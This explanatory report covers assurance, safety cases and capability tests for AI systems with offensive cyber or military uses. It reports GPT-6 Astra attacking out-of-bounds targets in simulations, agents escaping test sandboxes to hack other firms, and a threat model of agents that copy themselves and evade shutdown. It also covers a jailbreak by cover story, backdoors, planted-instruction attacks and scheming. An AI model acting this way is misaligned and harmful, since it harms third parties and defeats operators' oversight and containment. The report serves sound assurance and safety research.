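# Assurance tools for AI systems with offensive cyber or military capabilities

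## What assurance means for AI systems that can attack

AI assurance is the work of finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system over its life, so that confidence in the system rests on evidence. This definition is close to the one in *AI Assurance* (2024) by MITRE, a non-profit company that runs six research centres for the US government. Armed forces have long done this work on aircraft and missiles. They now need to do it for AI systems with offensive capability, which is the ability to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems, or to select or strike military targets. An official has to authorise such a system before anyone uses it, and needs reason to believe that it will do what its operators intend and a way to notice when it does not.

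Government experts at a summit hosted by MITRE in 2024 distinguished performance (whether a system does what its owners want) from assurance (whether it avoids doing what they do not want). Buyers will check performance without prompting, because a tool that cannot break into anything is useless to an attacker. Unwanted behaviour is harder to check for because nobody can list all of it in advance.

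### One agent, one network

Suppose a commander authorises an AI agent to enter only the network used to schedule an enemy army's fuel convoys. An agent is a program built around an AI model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The commander's staff write down the agent's limits. It may contact only listed addresses, must stop after three days, and must leave no copies of itself behind.

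Verification means showing that the agent meets this written specification. The staff could record every connection the agent makes in trials and check it against the list. Validation means showing that an agent which meets the specification also serves the purpose behind it. Suppose one address on the list changed hands last month and now belongs to a hosting company that serves a hospital. An agent that kept to the list would pass verification but could still break into the hospital's server. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, expresses verification as the question "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?"

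Dstl also separates a test from an evaluation. A test checks a single function against a pass mark, such as whether the agent halts when told to stop. An evaluation combines many tests with trial use to reach an overall judgement. For the commander's agent, the trial use would take place on a cyber range, a closed imitation of a real network where attacks do no harm. Defence organisations group these activities as TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). During the operation, people or programs monitor what the agent does, since it will meet situations that nobody foresaw. An assurance case organises all this evidence into a structured argument that the agent is acceptable for a stated use.

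The evidence should include some that counts against the agent. In Dstl's view, a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough. The stated use also matters, and speakers at MITRE's summit broadly agreed that assurance should focus on it more than on the model. If a model behaves well as an office assistant, the commander learns little about how it would behave inside an enemy network with hacking tools attached.

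### Three kinds of system

A general model with hacking ability is a commercial AI model, of the sort people use for writing and programming, that can also break into computers. By late 2026 the best of them were very strong attackers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two OpenAI models that beat the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured raw ability and did not show how much of it a member of the public could use. Assurance for a general model mostly means finding that out. Armed forces want the ability as well. US Cyber Command was piloting commercial models in 2026, its first year with dedicated AI money, and its AI officer's job covers offence as well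 as defence, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

An autonomous cyber agent plans and carries out network attacks over many steps with little or no human direction. It may well contain a general model. The commander's agent is of this type, and it has a real counterpart. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses public records to describe an Army Cyber Command programme for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight" as it moves through networks and neutralises targets. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and the Army picked one bid on 8 October 2026. In its June slides, the Army planned a prototype for around 23 November, but in October it had not yet awarded the contract. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports from leaked documents that the programme is "primarily focused" on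 offensive missions. In one example from the public slides, the software starts on a single laptop, searches the network for more machines, and copies itself to the Apple and Windows devices it discovers there. An assurance team would want to know how the software determines who owns those devices.

The agents that the Army already had at work were much more tightly controlled. A task force trained them in a sealed-off test environment, then let them onto the Army's own network while human operators checked their work, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that none of them "have strayed to this point". Two months earlier he had said that humans were still accountable for all risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to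 'hunt'*. National policy points towards wider use. The White House cyber strategy of March 2026 commits to adopting AI agents for "network defense and disruption", as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

The most extreme system in this category is the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It would run an entire campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision, performing at least as well as a sophisticated criminal group. Researchers who described the threat in 2026 expected it to depend on five tactics: establishing infrastructure, coordinating copies of itself, acquiring computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown, and improving its own capabilities. They treated such an agent as a weapon, and as an attacker in its own right if its operators lost control of it.

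An AI-enabled weapon or targeting system finds, selects or strikes physical targets. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in surveillance imagery, as a capability the military had already added to fielded systems. In later projects, AI has a larger part in decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) lists one project that trains AI pilots for air combat beyond visual range and another, Thunderforge, meant to propose courses of action to military planners. Much of the evidence on AI-enabled weapons and targeting systems concerns recognition, meaning whether the system correctly identifies a truck, for example, in bad light and under camouflage.

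### How these systems fail

Assurance has to deal with at least five sorts of failure, and evidence against one of them may be worth nothing against another.

- Outsiders misuse the system. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude software to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign against around 30 organisations. They got past the safeguards with a cover story, in which the model was working for a security firm on an authorised test. (Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as reported, the Congressional Research Service notes.) By late 2026 such misuse was common enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to warn of attackers using agent software built for red teams, the people who attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing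 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported the warning. A stolen copy of the commander's agent would serve the same attackers well.

- The agent pursues a goal that its operators did not intend, or reaches the intended goal by means they would have forbidden. It might get at the convoy schedule by breaking into a software supplier that serves forty other companies. This is close to what the UK institute saw when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) records attacks on out-of-bounds targets, at a higher rate than with two earlier OpenAI models, although the prompts asked only for the exercise to be completed. The blocking software was off, so the rates show what the model attempts and not what would get through in public use.

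- An enemy tampers with it. In Pentagon testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) warned that models are open to compromise at every point in their supply chain, from the first training data to final deployment. Dstl explains why the early end of that chain is so awkward. Altering a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour only in very specific circumstances, and ordinary tests are unlikely to hit on those circumstances. The late end is easier to picture: the enemy leaves a file on the convoy server with instructions in it, and the agent reads the file and follows them.

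- Agents interfere with one another. Two allied services send agents into overlapping networks. Each agent treats the other's activity as a defender's response and steps up its own, and the resulting outage is something neither service ordered. Both agents could have passed every test that their owners ran on them singly.

- The system is simply wrong. It misreads an address, or mistakes a backup server for the live one. The National Academies committee gave the example of a model that mislabels an object it never met in training, where the label then feeds a targeting decision. Occasional errors matter more in an attack than in most software, because the attacker may get only one try at a given stage before the defenders react. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, make this point against reading too much into benchmarks on which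 a model has several attempts.

### Why methods for ordinary software do not carry over

Software assurance is a mature field, and some of its methods still apply to AI agents. Records of who changed what are as useful as ever. An agent also contains plenty of ordinary code, which engineers can review and test in the usual way, but these methods work less well on the trained model.

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. "Contact only listed addresses" becomes a function that compares each outgoing address with the list, and a tester can try that function with good and bad addresses. Dstl describes traditional assurance cases as depending on this flow from broad intent to precise, testable detail. A trained model has no separate piece of code for each requirement. Developers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of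 examples, which capture the requirements only in the cases that somebody thought to include. Dotterrer and colleagues add that the resulting network is inherently hard to interpret, so engineers cannot recover the missing specification by inspecting it.

The commander's staff can still put the address check in ordinary code outside the model, and they should. But that code checks only addresses, so it cannot detect that an address now belongs to a hosting company, or that a permitted server is passing the agent's commands on to a forbidden one. The model has to make judgements of that kind, which the specification does not cover.

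The same model can also behave differently after a change in its instructions, its tools or the text it has just read. The National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training and behave in unanticipated ways. Established weapons testing is poorly suited to this. The US Air Force has traditionally run developmental tests, which check whether a system meets its technical specification, followed by operational tests, in which representative users try it under realistic conditions. It then clears systems that pass both for use in the field. The committee concluded that this sequence has worked for most weapon systems over some 70 years but fails for AI, because AI needs repeated retraining and so never reaches a finished version to clear.

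Dstl's rule is that any change of data, algorithm or hardware calls for new tests. Under that rule, some current practice seems to require a lot of retesting. Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between commercial models, and earlier test results may no longer hold after each switch. Eubank's task force retrains its agents between tasks and plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". That may be a sensible way to build trust, but a clean record under tight limits is weak evidence of how a retrained agent will behave under looser ones.

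Unlike metal fatigue, which does not change in response to test results, an enemy who learns how an agent works will look for inputs that break it. Ordinary software faces adaptive attackers too, but engineers can often fix a vulnerability permanently because the machine keeps commands and data apart. A language model takes in both as a single stream of text fragments, and Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that it has no principled way to tell a command it should carry out from text it should merely process. They cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past them with success rates above 90%. Resisting earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will resist new ones tailored to it.

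### What is special about attacking

Everything so far would apply in some degree to an AI system that runs a warehouse. Offensive systems have further difficulties of their own.

The people an offensive AI system is most likely to hurt by accident are third parties, who aren't customers of its owner. Most manufacturers stay careful because customers can complain, sue or go elsewhere. When an aircraft has a fault, for example, the airline and its passengers have every reason to find out and object. The hospital in the example agreed to nothing, has no dealings with the commander, and may never learn who broke its server. Cyber weapons had this problem before AI. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at control systems in Iran's nuclear facilities, went on to infect computers in several other countries.

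Its use is also secret. Users, journalists and outside researchers build up a public record of faults in civilian products. Much of what the public knows about ECHOTRIBBLE comes from a leak, and the organisers have not named the winning company. Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed may be accurate, but nobody outside can check it. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what cyber agents can do and the means of governing them. They attribute it partly to a circular problem, in which organisations delay agents they do not trust, but good rules require experience with agents in use. Secrecy probably makes this problem worse, since lessons from one unit's failures may never reach the next.

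Operators may cut contact with the agent on purpose, because reporting home creates traffic that defenders can spot and trace. In an "air-gapped" network, which has no outside connection, the agent cannot report home at all, and ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements include work in such networks. Most companies' monitoring assumes a live link. The National Academies committee found that this assumption also fails for aircraft and forward bases, which may not have high-bandwidth connections in a crisis. If the commander cannot see or reach the agent for three days, nearly all the evidence has to exist before launch, and any means of stopping the agent has to be deployed with it.

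Finally, an agent can use the ability being tested to undermine the test. A missile cannot alter the instruments on its test range, but a hacking trial puts an agent skilled at escaping networks inside a network and relies on that network to contain it. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents had broken out of their test sandboxes and hacked other organisations, including the machine-learning company Hugging Face, DefenseScoop reported. Evaluators can reduce this danger by simulating the environment. For its September tests, the UK institute used language models to simulate the entire scenario, so no action affected a real machine. Evaluators who do this must then argue that a model's behaviour in a simulated network is a fair guide to its behaviour in a real one.

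## Stating the safety claim and the argument for it

The commander in the running example may have test logs, an intelligence report on the convoy network and a supplier's promises, and still not know whether to launch. An assurance case connects this material to the decision. When its main claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and interest among AI developers has grown since 2024.

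*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Scope is easy to overlook, but a case written for three days of operation on one enemy network gives little assurance about a fourth day or a different network.

A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. "The agent halts after 72 hours" is a claim, and a log of forty trials in which it halted is evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it often takes one of two forms. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims and assumes that together they cover the original. Substitution replaces a claim about something that can't be tested, such as the enemy's network, with a claim about something that can, such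 as a cyber range, and assumes that the two are alike. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, the forty trials may all have used machines with accurate clocks, in which case they don't show that the agent would halt on time on an enemy machine whose clock is wrong.

### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could use this method for offensive cyber capability. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model is safe to release because it cannot cause unacceptable harm, even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues chose this argument because it was the simplest available and developers already relied on it, often without stating it explicitly.

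The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this claim by whether the attacks are conventional or novel. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim fails if the AI raises that person to the next skill tier, "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.

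The developer can't test the AI on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Ideally, the developer sets a threshold score by having non-experts and apprentices try the same exercises without the AI. It then runs the AI on the exercises and reports the score, along with evidence that it seriously tried to bring out the most the model can do (elicitation). A score below the threshold supports the claim about the proxy task, which supports the claim about the risk model, and so on up to the top-level claim.

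Goemans and colleagues attached defeaters, or reasons a step might fail, to many of these steps. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. A hostile state might train the model on its private collection of vulnerabilities and get stronger performance from it than the evaluators could.

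The branch on novel attacks was weaker. Nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet, so the developer offers monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attack. That argument would be hard to supply, because good monitoring is a reason to think that the developer will notice a new kind of attack but has little bearing on whether the model can produce one.

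The inability argument could hold only while the models stayed weak. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in its forthcoming Astra model. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. An inability case has to establish that a model *cannot* do something, so OpenAI was in effect admitting that it could no longer write one at that level.

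*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the point that a model too weak to cause harm in the hands of a skilled human hacker is probably too weak to cause it by hacking on its own. Once a model can help skilled hackers, its developer loses this easy reassurance about what the model might do unprompted, as well as about misuse.

For the commander's agent, the inability argument was never on offer. The army is buying the ability.

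### Safeguards, limits on use and trust

Developers have mostly shifted to arguing that something prevents a capable model from doing harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this shift as built into members' safety policies, which call for extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out what a safety argument based on safeguards would need. Its hypothetical developer pays a red team to get harmful answers out of a protected model and records how long each answer takes to get. The developer then estimates how long an attack would take without the model, how long it would take with an unprotected one, and how many people would be willing to spend that much time. Suppose an unprotected model cuts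 a job from forty weeks to ten, but evading the safeguards adds thirty-five. The job would then take forty-five weeks with the protected model, so the attacker would do better without it. The developer repeats the exercise after release and commits to fixing any weakness within about a month, before the estimated risk crosses a set threshold.

This argument needs evidence that the red team's requests resemble those of real attackers, that its members are more competent than the attackers they stand in for, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. The case also covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. One of its sub-claims is that the model cannot cause the harm in question except by helping novices along one particular route. This inability claim looks false for a strong hacking model, because the hackers behind the 2025 espionage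 campaign were not novices.

Safeguards that refuse hacking requests do not suit the commander, because the agent has to hack. Safeguards around the agent, such as an address filter and a timer, are more promising. However, having a month to respond does not help when the mission lasts three days and the link is cut.

A developer can also argue that a system is safe because its use is limited. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests and safeguards). The evidence for this argument is vetting records, access logs, and proof that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. Vetting matters because filtering by content has limits in this field. Anthropic explains that scanning code for flaws helps both defenders and attackers,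 so it does not intend to block all such work on its Fable 5 model. The commander's limits are tighter (one unit, one target, three days), but a single theft of the weights would defeat them.

The remaining argument is that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it will consistently behave well even though it could do the harm and nothing stops it. Evidence for this would have to include how the model behaves when it has both the means and the opportunity to break its rules, and some reason to think it will behave in real use as it does in tests. That is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. This argument is needed most for an agent that is out of contact, but GPT-6 Astra's out-of-bounds attacks in the UK institute's simulations seriously weaken it.

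### Two proposals for government buyers

The templates above are for companies deciding whether to release a model. A defence ministry also needs the system to work. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed an assurance process for the US Defense Department, where most of them worked. Their top claim is that the system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". An agent that caused no harm but failed to find the convoy schedule would not meet this claim, because it would not have achieved its intended outcome.

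The process has three phases. To prepare, the developer describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, then writes down the claims, the types of evidence that will support them and how reviewers will accept or reject the case. To establish assurance, the developer runs tests, fixes the problems they reveal, tests the system again and submits the case for acceptance. To maintain assurance, operators monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

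Much of the motivation is that specialists check systems separately. Kapusta and colleagues imagine penetration testers looking for familiar software vulnerabilities while a safety board certifies a robot's mechanical parts, but nobody checking whether a doctored image could make the robot swerve. A single top claim should force someone to check. They deliberately set no acceptable level of risk, prescribe no test methods and assign no roles, so a programme could follow every step and still set a very low safety standard.

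The British proposal deals with systems that somebody else built. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They recommend that supplier and customer fill in a shared document together, which they also call a system card. It has six parts:

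- a summary for senior decision-makers
- the mission and its legal basis
- the supply chain
- performance and security
- ethics
- plans for monitoring and review

Guidance would specify what counts as evidence, because suppliers tend to fill existing cards with opinion. Contracts would give the customer the right to audit the supplier, trace training data and preserve a snapshot of the system when harm occurs.

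This is closer than the American framework to what Cyber Command would need, since Cyber Command intends to use the strongest models available from any country, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Future of Cybersecurity*. But suppliers may be reluctant to share information, a limitation noted in the UK government's listing for The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that leading developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component, which customers could build into their own. Suppliers may also update a model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, so the version in use may no longer be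 the one the safety case covers.

Powell and Oswald organised the system card by topic because they judged full argument diagrams onerous to complete and hard to compare. This makes the card readable, but a reviewer could be satisfied with each topic and miss a failure that arises from two of them together.

### The commander's case, written out

For the convoy mission, the top claim might read: *If this unit uses the agent against the convoy-scheduling network for at most three days, the agent will copy the schedule without unacceptable harm to anyone outside that network.* The table gives the two levels below this claim. Its ratings are rough judgements of the evidence a well-run team could gather in late 2026.

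| Sub-claim | Leaf | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent gets the schedule | A1. It succeeds on a cyber range | Good: repeated trials |
| | A2. The range resembles the real network | Partial: depends on intelligence |
| B. It stays inside the convoy network | B1. A filter blocks every unlisted address | Good: the filter is ordinary code |
| | B2. Every listed address belongs to the convoy network | Partial: true on the day of the check |
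| | B3. It does not reach forbidden machines through permitted ones | Weak: trial behaviour only |
| C. It stops and leaves nothing behind | C1. A timer outside the model halts it | Good: the timer is ordinary code |
| | C2. No copies remain | Partial: staff can search the range, not the enemy's network |
| D. The enemy cannot turn it | D1. The model launched is the model tested | Good: staff compare digital fingerprints |
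| | D2. Training left no hidden trigger | Weak: ordinary tests are unlikely to hit one |
| | D3. Text planted on enemy machines does not redirect it | Weak: tailored attacks beat published defences |

Nearly all the good evidence is about ordinary code and file handling, while the weak evidence is all about how the model will behave. No amount of extra testing on the filter makes up for that weakness.

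Suppose that B2 is false because one address has passed to the hosting company that serves the hospital. The filter works as designed and lets the agent through. The agent breaks into the hospital's server, so B is false, and the top claim fails too, because it requires A, B, C and D all to hold. The other nine leaves can still be true, and the logs will look normal because every connection went to a listed address. The staff made the error of testing whether the agent connects only to listed addresses when they wanted to know whether it stays in the convoy network.

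They could repair the case by checking ownership again an hour before launch, or by narrowing the scope to the first day. They could also have the agent look for signs of a civilian system and withdraw if it finds any, although this makes the case depend more on the model's judgement, for which the evidence is weakest.

The table also has a gap, since none of its four sub-claims covers a clash with an allied service's agent. Goemans and colleagues thought that uncertainty over whether an analysis is complete was perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. A missing sub-claim is easy to overlook because nothing in the table marks its absence.

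Even a complete table would leave a lot of doubt, because small doubts add up. If the staff were 95% sure of each of the ten leaves, and the doubts were independent, they should be only about 60% sure of the top claim (0.95^10). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of calculation on a seven-component fragment of the Goemans template and found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in every component. They doubted that anyone could reach such levels for leaves that involve predictions.

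They also suggested that separate lines of argument for the same claim might improve the figures. If two sources on who owns an address are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, provided their errors are independent. If both draw on the same out-of-date registry, the second source would add almost nothing.

### Cases written to fit the decision

The main criticism of safety cases is that someone who has already decided to deploy a system can write one to justify the decision. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

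The best public test of this worry concerns an inability case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), because this would require both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human operator, and the model lacked at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe, to offset the bias of the people who wrote the case.

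The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. A key premise was that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples. They offered counter-examples that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent erroneous orders for 45 minutes.

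The CrowdStrike example is good, but Knight Capital is less convincing because its loss fell below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had published it as research, so the review does not establish that anyone reasoned backwards from a launch date. It does suggest that capable authors, working in the open, can leave a central premise almost unsupported without noticing.

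As a remedy, the reviewers propose the counter-case, a structured argument that the system is *unsafe*. In theirs, they criticised DeepMind's reliance on test results, on human oversight, and on checks of the product but not the organisation. The method seems to work, in that the team found problems that matter to the decision. One round took six people about four person-months in total, which is a small effort for a weapons programme but slow for a company that releases models every few months. A counter-case also has no effect unless somebody has to answer it, and that depends on how independent the reviewers are.

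Feakins and colleagues accept much of Greenblatt's complaint, but blame it on developers who write the safety case at the end, around tests of a finished model. They would start earlier, because they argue that aircraft are safe to fly due to engineering decisions made throughout development, not successful test flights. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a way to do this, in which engineers list the ways each control in a system could go wrong, then build the argument from that list. An analyst who starts from hazards has less freedom to leave out awkward ones. An army that buys a finished model is too late to influence its training, but can still apply the method to everything it builds around the model.

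Another worry is that the people who sign a case may not understand it, especially if they are in a hurry and AI has written part of the text. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a short case about their own understanding, with evidence that they can explain the argument, predict what follows from it and challenge it, and a list of what they do not understand. The idea is attractive for a commander, but so far its designers have tried it only on a fictional robotics company and a published argument about AI and human extinction. They have not yet given the tests to a real decision-maker.

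The easiest protection may be to settle the terms in advance. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that a case specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and Kapusta and colleagues have developers write the claims and the required types of evidence before assessment begins. But their process has a loophole, because developers are told to keep iterating until reviewers accept the case, and there is no step for giving up. If the commander's staff could rerun the trials with easier targets until the agent passed, the final log would be accurate but nearly worthless. The staff would need to set the pass marks beforehand, keep the failed runs in the file, and specify which results would cancel the mission.

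## Measuring how well a system can attack, and doing so safely

Only two rows of the commander's table concerned the cyber range, but how well the agent can attack affects most of the other rows too. An agent that can break into a hardened network is more likely to get around a badly built filter, and a stolen copy of it is more useful to a thief. The commander's staff need to measure this ability so that they can predict whether the agent will get the convoy schedule and decide how securely to hold the agent. Overestimating the ability is the more serious mistake in the first case, and underestimating it is the more serious mistake in the second.

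### From a threat model to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who attacks what, by which steps, and where the attacker would get stuck without AI. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for these points, because a model that helps where attackers normally fail matters more than one that speeds up an easy step. Its members have mostly settled on two scenarios. In one, a model lets people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks, and in the other, it carries out a whole attack with no human involved.

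The Forum notes that company frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. An army is that kind of attacker, so the commander's staff could not use a company's threat model unchanged. Theirs would describe expert operators, a defended military network and three days without contact. They would need a second threat model for someone who steals the agent.

Evaluators then choose tasks to represent the threat. The smallest tasks are in single-exploit benchmarks, which give the model a known software flaw and require a working attack on it. ExploitGym, which researchers from UC Berkeley and three other institutions published in May 2026, has 898 tasks based on real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. In the original results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), as quoted in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack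 against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). A high score shows that a model can exploit a known flaw, but not whether it could have found the flaw or what it would do after breaking in.

Capture-the-flag tasks test a wider range of skills, including finding flaws, breaking codes and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 narrow tasks of this general sort, graded by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suited technical people with little security background, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 experts with more than ten. A good score shows which individual skills a model has. But unlike real targets, the tasks are designed to have solutions. The expert score is also coarse, because with only eight tasks,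 solving one more raises it by 12.5 percentage points.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine the skills. The institute's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A good score shows that the model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. However, the institute says that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a model can score well while setting off many of them. This is a serious omission for military use, where an operation may depend on staying undetected in an enemy network for days.

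A model's rank on one kind of test poorly predicts its rank on another. The institute compared two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with older closed ones. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only as well as the earlier Opus 4.5 on ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. The institute treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell from where a model stalls whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

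### Bringing out the model's best

Evaluators start elicitation by giving the model tools and switching off the filters that block hacking requests. They also decide how many attempts to allow and how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt may use. These decisions can change a score as much as switching to a different model would.

Suppose the agent solves a task on 30% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). The 83% figure is the better guide to the danger from a thief with a stolen copy, who can keep trying. The commander may get only one attempt before the defenders react, so the mission's chance of success is better judged by the 30% figure. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model solved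 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. Like the 83% figure, this result is more useful for judging the danger from theft than a mission's chance of success.

A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a sign of weak elicitation. In spring 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, each with 100 million tokens, and the institute noted that performance was still improving at that limit, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Another sign is a newer model doing worse than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Opus 4.6, and the records showed that it often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. Such a low score may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill, and an evaluator might raise it by changing the instructions.

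Refusals can also hide a model's ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the institute overcame this by asking again. It admits that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up to them. To check whether the token limit had distorted its comparison with closed models, it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and ran its full set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed models as before, so the lower limit had not distorted the comparison.

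Small samples are a problem even with good elicitation. The earlier version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one completed it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

### The newest results

The strongest recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models beat in late 2026. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The model starts with a connection but no login, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For GPT-6.2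 Astra, the medians were 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Zorz also lists the institute's reservations. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. One of Windows' own protections was off because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines, the software lacked recent patches, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The missing defenders probably matter most, because an attacker facing them would also have to stay hidden for 15 hours, which is a different task. Newer patches would only make the existing task harder. Zero Energy shows that these models can find a route through a well-built network on their own when nobody is monitoring it.

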